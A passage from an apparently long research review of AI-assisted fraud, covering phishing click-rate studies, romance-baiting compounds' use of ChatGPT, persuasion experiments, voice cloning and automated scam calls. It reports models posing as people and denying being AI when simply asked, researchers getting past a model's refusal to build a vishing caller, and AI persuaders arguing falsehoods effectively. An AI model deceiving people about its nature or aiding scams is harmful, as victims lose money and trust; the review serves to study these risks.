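or 10 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 74%. For the difference between two such groups, the margin is about 28 points either way. The study therefore failed to find a difference between AI and experts, which is weaker than showing that they are equally good. It gives much firmer support to the claim that the AI-tailored emails beat the control email, because a gap of 42 points is too large to blame on chance.

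The experts' email was also the same for every volunteer except for the name. The researchers wrote one invitation to join a multidisciplinary research project, which suited almost everyone because the volunteers were students and researchers. The AI wrote to each volunteer about that person's own work. The study therefore compares AI emails tailored to individuals with one good email aimed at a narrow audience. It doesn't show how the AI would have done against a person who had researched each volunteer.

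A formatting mistake adds to the uncertainty. In 11 of the experts' 24 emails, the link extended through the rest of the text. Eight of those 11 recipients (73%) clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who got the email as intended. Heiding and colleagues wonder whether the mistake made the email look more human, but acknowledge that the difference may be due to chance. A few more or fewer clicks would have changed the overall result from a tie to a win for one side.

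### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree about how often people click and about whether AI can match a person. These disagreements probably have different causes.

How people were recruited and whether they were warned can explain much of the difference in click rates, because both affect every kind of email. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had signed up to receive emails related to their interests and had no particular reason to suspect phishing. The Braunschweig staff had not volunteered, and their employer had just told them to watch for phishing. People clicked generic emails about twice as often in Heiding and colleagues' study as in Braunschweig (12% against 6%, counting only Braunschweig staff with public information), and emails by human experts a little over twice as often (54% against 24%). Rates also vary widely between workplaces. Czybik and colleagues cite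 an experiment by Weinz and colleagues in which generic AI-written emails had click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies.

However, people clicked on Heiding and colleagues' AI-tailored emails about five times as often as on the Braunschweig ones (54% against 10%). If the choice of volunteers roughly doubled every rate, something else must also have helped the AI. The most likely cause is that Heiding and colleagues used two of the strongest models available in 2024, while the Braunschweig models were small enough to run on a single graphics card. When Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few people who had agreed to it, it produced better profiles than their own system had. Heiding and colleagues' system also started with more information, since it knew each volunteer's university and field.

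The human-written emails also differed. In the Braunschweig study, their writer had read about each recipient, while Heiding and colleagues compared the AI emails with one text written for the whole group. That single text would be easier for the AI to match.

Email delivery probably explains little of the difference between the two studies' results. Heiding and colleagues' emails had to pass ordinary spam filters, while the Braunschweig emails did not. But filters blocked none of the AI-written emails Heiding and colleagues sent, and the team dropped the generic messages that filters had blocked in pilot tests. Both studies therefore largely measured how people reacted to emails they received.

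The Braunschweig study is the better guide to how often staff at a large organisation would click on such emails when they arrive unprompted, though its click rate for AI-written emails is probably lower than today's models would achieve. Heiding and colleagues show what stronger models could do, but their recipients were expecting to hear from strangers. Neither study compares a strong model with a skilled person who tailors each email, in a sample large enough to detect a difference.

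### Company tests since 2023

In early comparisons, phishing emails written by people worked better than those written by AI. In 2023 IBM tested an email by ChatGPT against one by its own specialists, whom companies hire to attack them and find weaknesses, sending each to more than 800 employees of a healthcare company. Axios' *ChatGPT-written phishing emails are already scary good* (2023) reported that 14% clicked on the specialists' email and 11% on ChatGPT's. Employees also reported ChatGPT's email as suspicious more often.

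IBM's specialists had found a blog post about the target company's new wellness programme and presented their email as a survey about it. ChatGPT's email was about career advancement, a topic that could have suited almost any company. The test therefore partly compared a specific email with a general one. Because it used only one email from each, it cannot establish that people in general write better phishing emails than ChatGPT did. Even for these two emails, the margin of error on the three-point gap is about three points. The difference in effort was much larger, since ChatGPT's email took five minutes and IBM's team usually needs 16 hours.

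People also wrote more effective phishing emails than a GPT model did in *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), an experiment with 112 participants. The click rate was 69% to 79% for emails written by people following a set of rules for persuasive phishing, 30% to 44% for emails written by the GPT model, and 19% to 28% for the control emails.

Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to recognise phishing, has repeated its comparison over two years. Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) gives these click rates:

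| Date of test | AI | Human specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% |

Hoxhunt concludes that AI improved by 55% relative to people, from 31% worse to 24% better. But Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) points out that the AI's click rate was highest in 2023, while the rate for human emails had fallen by almost half. The recipients were all Hoxhunt customers, so they may have learned to recognise the human specialists' emails.

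Hoxhunt also changed its method. In 2023 it gave ChatGPT a single request, while in the later rounds it used an AI agent that it had built and kept improving. Hoxhunt warns against comparing the 2023 rates directly with the later ones. The agent both wrote new phishing emails and improved ones that people had written, and the published rates don't separate the two, so some of the successful emails may have started as human drafts.

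The March 2025 result is still interesting because the agent sent 70,000 emails in that round, far more than any university experiment. But Hoxhunt sells both the training and the agent, so it benefits if companies conclude that AI has overtaken people at phishing and that they need new training. It has not published enough about the human-written emails for outsiders to check the comparison.

Hoxhunt's 2023 data also suggest that click rates depend more on the recipient than on the author. Hoxhunt reported click rates of over 14% among less trained users and 2% to 4% among experienced ones, a much bigger difference than between messages written by ChatGPT and those written by specialists.

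These tests are consistent with the plausible view that people were better than AI at writing phishing messages in 2023 and that AI had largely caught up by 2025. They do not measure how fast that happened, because the models, recipients and human competitors all changed between tests.

### Newer models

Research papers take time to appear, so even experiments published in 2026 tested models that are now old. Heiding and colleagues' 2026 paper used models from 2024, and Francia and colleagues used GPT-4o. The Reuters test used the most recent models among these click experiments, from the summer of 2025, but it included no emails written by people.

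Some newer research uses people's ratings of emails instead of click counts. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had one group rate emails that AI had tailored using public social media data, and another group rate real spear-phishing emails from an industry collection. The researchers had ethical concerns about testing the emails on their intended targets. Ratings can show whether an email looks genuine, but people judging emails for a study are probably more attentive than people clearing their inboxes.

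Current models would probably beat the 10% in Braunschweig in a repeat of the trial, though nobody has yet measured by how much. The best open-weight models of 2026 are far more capable than the small ones used there, so an attacker can have both a strong model and privacy. Czybik and colleagues treat their hand-tailored emails as an upper bound on what better models could achieve, but the 24% those emails reached is only what one person managed in seven minutes per email. An AI, or a person with more time, might do better.

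### What a click shows

A click shows that an email reached someone who found it interesting or credible enough to follow the link, but not that the person would then have typed in a password or sent money. Some people click out of curiosity. In Braunschweig, 11 recipients of AI-tailored emails completed a questionnaire afterwards. They gave curiosity as their strongest motive and said they had felt little pressure, though so few responses are weak evidence at best.

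Far fewer people can enter their login details than click on a phishing email. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails that a large research university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff clicked on 12.47% of the emails. In the exercises that recorded whether people entered their login details, 2.99% of recipients did. The two figures cover different sets of exercises, but they suggest that perhaps one click in four led to someone entering their login details.

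Nobody knows whether that ratio holds for AI-tailored emails. These exercises predate modern assistants, and their emails were not tailored to individuals. People convinced by a personal email might also trust the next page more, in which case click rates would understate the advantage of tailoring. Or the extra clicks might come from people who were just curious and would have stopped at the login page. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click on a phishing link earns the attacker anything, so they used figures from legitimate marketing in their calculations.

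The value of a higher click rate also depends on how many people the attacker can email. Suppose an attacker emails an office of 20 people who click independently at the rates found in Braunschweig. If p is the click rate, the chance that at least one person clicks is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰, or about 70% for generic emails (p = 5.9%) and 89% for AI-tailored ones (p = 10.4%). In an organisation with thousands of staff, someone will almost certainly click on either kind. Tailoring therefore matters most to an attacker targeting one person or a small group.

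Click rates also don't measure how often people report phishing emails. Staff reported 5.62% of the emails that Hydari and colleagues studied, and a single early report can let a security team warn everyone else. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, participants who did not intend to click were less likely to report more personal emails and more likely to delete them. If people do the same at work, security teams could take longer to notice tailored emails, even when recipients don't click.

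## Long conversations and the building of trust

A phishing email can succeed with one click, but romance-baiting takes weeks of conversation, because the scammer needs time to earn the victim's trust. Until recently only people could hold such conversations, so the number of workers limited the number of victims.

Suppose an operation has W workers, each worker keeps up k conversations at once, and a conversation lasts T weeks. The number of conversations it can finish in a week is then

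W × k / T

Suppose a scam operation has 260 workers, each holding 30 conversations at a time, and each conversation lasts six weeks. The operation then finishes an average of 1,300 conversations a week. To double that number, it has to find another 260 workers, give up on slow targets sooner, or make each worker talk to more people and pay less attention to each.

Criminal groups in Southeast Asia have forced many of their workers to run online scams. PBS's *Criminal gangs increasingly lure victims to work in online scam centers* cites estimates that scam compounds in the region could hold hundreds of thousands of trafficked people. They come from more than 80 countries, according to UN News (2026), and recruiters look for people who speak English well and often have degrees. An AI assistant can make up for much of what a worker lacks in English.

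Some scam workers already talk to far more people than anyone could get to know. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme FRONTLINE, describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. He played a 28-year-old woman from Singapore and said he chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in a month, so most of these contacts must have ended after a few messages. He used software built on American AI models, so these figures already include some help from AI.

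### The three stages of romance-baiting

Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into contact, trust and extraction. They interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, of whom 115 were low-level scammers. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also spoke to five victims.

In the contact stage, workers send opening messages in bulk, often pretending to have reached a wrong number, or approach people through dating and social media profiles. They soon ask about each person's job, family and investing experience, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. They move the others to an encrypted messaging app, away from the first platform's moderators.

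The trust stage lasts weeks or months. The worker writes every day as an invented person, following a script and a detailed life story. One survivor posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry, because that job explained the character's money and most men would not ask much about it. The worker gradually brings up investing, as advice from a friend who has done well.

Senior staff then take over to extract the money. The victim sees false profits on a fake trading platform and can often withdraw a little real money at first. After that, the scammers press for larger and more urgent investments. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers invent fees or freeze the account. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

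Most of the work in a scam comes before anyone asks for money. Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the roughly 300 staff in one division of a compound in Myanmar worked on making contact and building trust. The other 40 or so handled extraction, management, money laundering and technical work. The researchers also apply the 87% figure to scam labour in general, though they measured it only in that division. Dividing the work this way is probably common, because 127 of the study's 145 insiders described systematic handovers from one group of staff to another.

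An assistant could do nearly everything in the first two stages, since the work is mostly writing friendly messages, remembering what the other person said and sorting people by their answers. The main exception is the occasional video call, for which compounds use stand-ins or face-swapping software.

Extraction is harder to automate. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that only the most skilled staff handle it, because a mistake can waste weeks of work. It also involves running the fake platform and laundering the money. But much of the work is still done through text, and some scammers already use assistants to write the messages that press victims to pay. Scammers seem reluctant to automate this stage more because they fear mistakes than because of limits on what an assistant can write.

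### How scam workers use assistants

Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI. All 34 used ChatGPT daily, and 30 said they had instructions to hide their location when using it. At least three-quarters described each of three uses: polishing their drafts, for example to sound like an upper-class professional; translating, so that they could write to people in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Italian; and pasting in a victim's messages to have it draft the reply.

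Fewer than 35% described anything closer to automation. Some compounds used AI to write many versions of the opening message, or tried having one worker use AI-written replies to answer several victims at once. Gressel and colleagues heard that some groups had automated the contact stage, but nobody reported an AI running the whole trust stage, or the whole scam, without people. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than automation.

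The third routine use is close to full automation, though. When ChatGPT reads the conversation and writes the reply, the worker only has to copy text from one window to another and notice when a reply doesn't fit.

These interviews may understate how far automation has gone, because they ended in 2025 and included only people who had reached physical safety. But company investigations from the same period found much the same pattern. According to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), all the scam networks the company had banned that year used its models mainly to work faster and on a larger scale. Most had added AI to existing scams rather than inventing new ones.

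Even translation can change how a scam builds trust. One network, probably in Cambodia, invited people to a WhatsApp group where half a dozen successful investors seemed to be discussing their trades. The scammers had invented the investors, written all their messages in Chinese and translated the whole conversation at once.

Senior Interpol officials said that cheap AI tools were helping scam centres reach more potential victims at high speed, even as governments tried to close the centres, according to The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026).

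### A week of texting with an AI

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could handle the trust stage by itself. They recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer texted with two partners for at least 15 minutes each per day. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent that relied mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the conversation.

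Both partners followed plans based on real scammers' manuals but kept the conversation friendly rather than romantic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Thirty-two people began the main study and 22 finished it.

*AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) reported that the volunteers trusted the AI more than the person, rating them an average of 3.78 and 3.31 respectively on a scale of 1 to 5. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about seven times in a thousand (p = 0.007). The AI's lead was clearest on questions about emotional trust and feeling connected. Its lead on whether the partner seemed reliable could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

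The volunteers also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. Several praised it as kind and attentive, and one called its company "almost addictive". It sometimes made glaring mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name, but they accepted a simple apology.

Forty-six per cent of the volunteers installed the app that the AI suggested, and 18% installed the person's. In a group of 22, that is about 10 people against 4. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but it comes down to six people. Each volunteer received both requests, so the comparison depends entirely on those who agreed to one and not the other. If everyone who installed the person's app also installed the AI's, then six volunteers favoured the AI and none favoured the person. The probability of so one-sided a result by chance is

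2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03

But if just one volunteer installed only the person's app, the split becomes seven to one and the probability rises to about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The percentages fit either case, so the evidence that the AI won more trust is stronger than the evidence that it got more people to act.

The researchers also had the person and the AI make different requests, to avoid making volunteers suspicious. The person recommended a puzzle game, while the AI asked volunteers to try a productivity app that it claimed to have worked on. People may be more willing to try a friend's own work than to download a game, so the AI may have had the easier request. Swapping the apps for half the volunteers would have dealt with this.

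The human partners weren't real scammers, either. Greenberg describes the person as an expert in romance scams, but according to Gressel and colleagues, the human partners came from the first author's university and had six hours of training. The researchers think that real scammers, with months of practice, would do better. That is plausible, but someone handling a hundred conversations in a compound might also do worse than a person with time to spare. The experiment also did not include workers who already use ChatGPT, who are the real competition for a fully automated scammer.

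The study's setting made both partners' task easier. They introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave volunteers a reason to think they were safe. Volunteers had also agreed to chat every day, whereas real scammers lose many targets in the first few messages. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings, so the 46% figure does not show how many people would lose money.

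Greenberg reports that only one volunteer worked out unaided that a partner was an AI. But when the researchers told the volunteers that one of their two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mostly to hindsight, since people reinterpret small oddities once they know the truth. Still, guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the conversations must have contained real clues. More volunteers might have noticed them if someone had warned them at the start.

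Safeguards have changed since the experiment in early 2025. Anthropic told Greenberg that it had added new ways of detecting fraud and now tests every new model on simulated romance scams. Its Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately throughout 97% of those conversations. The researchers replied that the simulations probably include the request for money, which is much easier to recognise than the weeks of friendly talk before it.

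In their own newer tests, they instructed recent models to pose as people. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted to being an AI. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 admitted it when somebody called the deception unethical and demanded the truth. But when somebody simply asked whether it was a bot, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of the conversations and Claude never did. This is some improvement on the 2025 models, which never admitted it at all, but a suspicious victim is most likely to ask the simple question.

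### What people still did in real operations

The network of dating apps that Anthropic discovered in April 2026 comes closest to automated trust-building on a large scale. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks while posing as more than 4,700 invented people. The network had at least 25,000 users, so this was an average of at most 94 messages per user. A person who sent a message every 30 seconds for 12 hours would send 1,440 a day, so matching Claude's output would take about 117 people working all 14 days.

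The company still hired people for what Claude could not do. About a quarter of the profiles that users saw belonged to real gig workers, who made live video calls and followed users back on social media to make the apps seem genuine. These workers wrote little themselves. For each match, another AI model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. The company paid them for each message, call and follow.

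The apps also avoided the difficult last stage of romance-baiting, which needs a fake investment and a skilled closer. Users paid to keep chatting, so every extra day of conversation brought in money. The case is therefore good evidence that AI can keep thousands of people talking at once, but weaker evidence that it could persuade them to hand over their savings. Anthropic gives no figure for what users spent or how many believed their matches were real. Some users evidently began to suspect a bot, because the software kept track of which ones did.

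OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian operation it calls "Date Bait", which targeted Indonesian men with social media advertisements for an exclusive dating service. The advertisements led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of woman and relationship the man wanted, and sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There, automated software and human workers using ChatGPT continued the conversation.

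After building trust, the receptionist handed the man over to a "mentor", a person who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to complete a series of tasks, each requiring a larger payment. Finally, the scammers invented fees to get one last large sum and then blocked him. The operation had separate teams for finding targets, playing the receptionist and supervising. Automation had therefore gone furthest at the start of the scam, as one would expect from the interviews by Gressel and colleagues, and people took over as the sums grew.

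The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify these figures, and workers or managers may have had reasons to exaggerate them. OpenAI also thinks the scam worked in large part because its targeted advertisements reached likely victims.

Another operation in the same report, also very likely from Cambodia, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as lawyers who could recover the money, then charged fees in advance. They carried on the conversations themselves and used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from victims, sometimes in the style of an American lawyer. They also used it to create social media posts and forged documents.

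The same was true of a network in or near the Cambodian city of Poipet. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes workers who moved between romance, investment and gambling scams and also impersonated the police. ChatGPT drafted and translated their messages and helped create false identities. The network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Its users wrote of individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI again could not confirm the losses.

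The network also used ChatGPT to manage its workforce. It created advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and work permits, and kept records of workers' debts and fines. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. This is good evidence that the network still depended on human labour in 2026, because an operation that had replaced its workers with AI would not need to recruit chatters or stop them leaving.

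None of these company reports could have picked up a fully automated scam that ran on a private copy of an open-weight model.

### Whether AI persuades better than paid people

Experiments with far more participants than the week of texting have tested whether talking with an AI can change what people think or do. The human persuaders in these experiments earned money for succeeding, but none of the experiments involved romance or fraud.

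Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people online for *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Some took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question and were paid for correct answers. During the quiz, most of them chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid for winning them over. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

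| Outcome | Claude | Paid people |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right answer when the persuader argued for it | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Chose the wrong answer when the persuader argued for it | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude's lead over human persuaders was larger when it argued for something false. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a person tried to mislead them and to 55.1% when Claude did, about twice as large a drop. Even so, people rejected the wrong answer more often than not.

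Claude's advantage over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, mostly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After a quiz-taker stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, Claude's success rate with that person fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Human persuaders had no such drop. Quiz-takers seem to have learned that Claude was unreliable.

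A scammer may be able to avoid this problem for a long time. Someone in a romance scam can rarely check a story about a lonely childhood or a successful business, whereas a quiz-taker often knows the answer to at least one question and can spot a false claim. The fake trading platform also shows profits that support the lie.

Liu and colleagues compared a second model, DeepSeek v3, with the human persuaders from the first experiment and found no reliable difference overall. The model did better than people only when arguing for wrong answers, succeeding 34.7% of the time compared with their 28.2%. The human persuaders in both comparisons were ordinary online workers, who may not have been especially good at persuasion.

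In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used much stronger human opponents. Across four experiments with 6,923 participants, they compared leading AI models with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters and professional fundraisers. In three of the experiments, participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how many points each group moved opinions compared with a neutral chat, and how many points further AI moved them.

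| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

AI also persuaded people to give away small amounts of money. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. The fundraisers came from a company that had spent seven years collecting for the same charity. People give pennies from an unexpected bonus to a well-known charity far more readily than they send savings to a stranger, but the experiment did measure real payments rather than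 just opinions.

The AI's advantage appears to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters given extra coaching disappeared. Across groups, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

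This matters for romance-baiting because a scammer posing as a person can't answer every text with 300 words in under a second. The slower AI is therefore the better comparison, and it was only as persuasive as the best human group, the coached debaters. That would be more than enough for a criminal. The debaters had years of competitive experience and many hours of paid preparation, while workers in the compounds copy from scripts, and an equally skilled AI can hold thousands of conversations at once.

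Political debate, however, is a poor model for how scammers win affection. The debaters and the AI persuaded people mainly with facts, whereas the volunteers who texted with an AI for a week praised its warmth and attention. The trust experiment by Gressel and colleagues is therefore closer to a real scam, but it had only 22 participants, and nobody has yet repeated it with hundreds of people or with practised scammers as the human partners.

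The effects of a single conversation also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and a separate follow-up found no lasting effect on donations. These results are reassuring about one-off persuasion attempts, but less so about romance-baiting, where the scammer writes every day until the victim pays.

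## Cloned voices, faces and automated phone calls

People who doubt a message often ring the sender or ask for a video call, because a familiar voice or face used to be good evidence of who was there. Voice cloning weakens that evidence because it can imitate a particular person's voice from a recording, sometimes a short one. Face-replacement software can put one person's face over another's during a live video call. A scammer can then ring an accountant pretending to be the chief executive, or a grandmother pretending to be her grandson, in a voice that sounds like theirs.

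With either tool, the words must come from a scammer who does the talking or from an AI assistant that listens to the victim and composes each answer for the cloned voice to speak. This limits what an assistant's safeguards can prevent. A company that stops its assistant from helping with fraud has no control over another firm's cloning service, and a scammer who does the talking doesn't need an assistant.

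Imitating a voice on a large scale does not require an AI assistant, as a robocall in January 2024 showed. Tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire heard what sounded like President Biden telling them not to vote in the state's primary. The message lasted 40 seconds and could not reply to listeners. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that a magician made the audio for $150, using a service that offered cloning for as little as $5 a month. The political consultant behind the call was fined $6 million.

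### Does it sound like the same person?

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 Americans and asked 304 listeners whether pairs of clips came from the same person. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners the same question, using clips of 100 American public figures from interviews and podcasts. The table shows how often listeners answered "same". The first column of figures gives medians across listeners and the second gives averages.

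| The two clips | Barrington and colleagues | Tang and Groh |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

Both clones and genuine recordings passed for the speaker less often in the newer study, so the lower result for clones may not mean that they have become less convincing. The speakers in the 2025 study made all their recordings for researchers through the same web application, while Tang and Groh used different broadcasts, across which the same person can sound quite different. In both studies, a clone passed for the person less often than a genuine recording did, but far more often than a stranger's voice did.

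Some clones were much better than others. In 26% of the 400 pairs in which Tang and Groh matched a clone with the real speaker's voice, most listeners thought they were hearing two different people. All these clones came from one commercial system, so other systems may do better or worse.

### Does it sound human?

Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 listeners to judge whether single clips were real or AI-generated. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 50 listeners each, two of which included clones.

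| Experiment | Clones judged human | Real voices judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with other AI voices added | 70% | 72% |

The listeners in the two smaller experiments could barely tell clones from people. Lavan and colleagues used clips of single sentences read aloud and removed breaths and background noise from all of them, which took away clues that a voice was real. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips and unscripted speech more accurately. In a follow-up with only 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones, so keeping a suspicious caller talking may help a little.

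Good clones also make people doubt real voices. In the third experiment by Lavan and colleagues, listeners heard real recordings mixed with cruder artificial voices instead of clones, and judged 81% of the real recordings human. When the same recordings were mixed with clones, the figure was 62%. This suspicion could lead people to disbelieve a real relative who calls for help.

Earlier results were slightly more encouraging. *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) found that 529 listeners spotted 73% of fake speech. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 studies. Many reported accuracy between 60% and 80%, but several of these used fakes from 2021 or earlier.

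Most research has tested voices the listeners did not know personally. Relatives might be better at spotting a clone, because people recognise familiar voices more reliably than unfamiliar ones. But Gohsen and colleagues cite a result in which people who knew a university professor identified a clone of the professor's voice as fake in only 37% of cases.

Few studies use the words of an actual scam. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played the openings of bank, tax and prize scams to 22 people, who correctly judged whether the speaker was human 37.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The study used only two artificial voices, neither of them a clone, and two human speakers, so the score may reflect peculiarities of those four voices. Listeners relied heavily on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the artificial voices also had.

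People in these experiments were listening carefully, while a scam victim may be thinking about a daughter in hospital. Gohsen and colleagues found that a simple memory task did not generally make their 30 participants worse at spotting clones, but such a task does not simulate panic well. Training listeners helps only modestly, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026).

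The voice is only part of what makes a call believable. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* describes ten telephone phishing experiments, conducted without warning on 3,000 people at a university. Displaying a false caller number significantly increased the chance that they would reveal their US Social Security number.

### An AI that makes the whole call

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (vishing is phishing by voice), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested ViKing, a system that could hold an entire scam call. A commercial language model generated the words, and ready-made artificial voices, not cloned ones, spoke them. The model at first refused an openly deceptive instruction, but the researchers got around its safeguards.

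In one experiment, 240 paid volunteers each played a secretary at an invented company and answered three calls. Two calls were harmless. In the third, the caller tried to get the chief executive's direct phone number or the secretary's login details or Social Security number, all of them made up. The volunteers learned only afterwards that the callers were AI. They were split into four groups of 60, each given stronger warnings than the one before.

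| Instructions to the group | Disclosed the information |
|---|---|
| Behave professionally | 46 (77%) |
| Do not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 (58%) |
| The same, with examples such as passwords | 23 (38%) |
| A stronger warning, mentioning past phone attacks on the company | 20 (33%) |

In total, 124 people (52%) disclosed the information. Warnings evidently helped, though the small difference between the last two groups could easily be due to chance. A third of the volunteers given the strongest warning still disclosed the information.

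ViKing often succeeded without passing as human. Once the volunteers knew the truth, 82% said they had recognised an AI immediately or after a few exchanges. Since 52% disclosed the information, at least a third of all the volunteers both disclosed it and later said they had recognised an AI. Some may have exaggerated how early they noticed, or noticed only in a call after the one that deceived them. An artificial voice does not prove that a call is fraudulent, because honest businesses use artificial voices too. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a radio host in Brisbane who took several minutes to realise that a property salesman called "Daniel" was an AI.

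The role-play probably made disclosure more likely, because the volunteers' job was to be helpful and they had nothing to lose by giving away an invented password. Only 298 of the 1,099 people who signed up completed the study, and no human caller made the same requests for comparison. But ViKing often paused for a second or two before answering and sometimes talked over people, which newer systems would probably do less.

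*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) tested newer voices in a much larger study, but without live conversation. In the study, 4,100 US adults listened to a recording of a scam call or read a transcript, then said whether they would comply. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might. The figure reached 36% for a call that used a cloned voice to pose as a relative in distress. But participants had to imagine that the speaker was their own relative. A clone of a real relative's voice might be more persuasive, or participants might notice that it sounded wrong.

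Participants rated the best AI voices about as highly as human ones. A caller's persuasiveness rating predicted compliance better than any other rating, including how human the caller sounded. Participants correctly identified about 70% of the AI callers, but they also mistook most of the human callers for AI, so much of their apparent skill came from suspecting callers in general. Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main risk at present is cheap automation, since they found no superhuman persuasion.

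Scimex's *How vulnerable are older people to online scams?* describes an experiment that measured people's actual behaviour rather than what they said they would do. Researchers posing as an invented government agency contacted 644 people with an average age of about 86, and 16.4% fell for the scam completely. The similarity to the other study's 16.5% is a coincidence, because the two studies had different participants, used different scams and counted different things. No similar experiment has yet tested a live AI caller.

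### What a recording could not do

Scam robocalls usually need a person to take over once the target responds. An AI caller can do much of that person's job, including answering questions, responding to doubts and changing its request when the first one fails.

When volunteers asked ViKing to prove who it was, it invented a surname, a job title, an email address and a phone number. Invented details could also give it away. One volunteer ended the call after it made up the chief executive's name. It also gave up easily. Of the 116 people who did not disclose the information, 48 put the request off, for example by suggesting an email or a transfer to a colleague, and the system then hung up, whereas a determined human scammer might have kept pressing.

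Automating calls could save more labour than automating text chats, because a scam worker can talk to only one person at a time on the phone. Criminals already find live calls worth paying people to make. Voice phishing overtook email phishing as a way into organisations' systems in 2025, according to a report by the security firm Mandiant cited in North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *‘Vishing’ Is a Growing Social Engineering Threat* (2026). Mandiant describes a live person steering these conversations, so the finding is evidence of how well conversation works but doesn't show how often criminals automate it. It is also unclear whether an AI could build trust by phone over many days. The week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues didn't test this, because it prohibited calls, voice notes and video.

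### The Arup transfer

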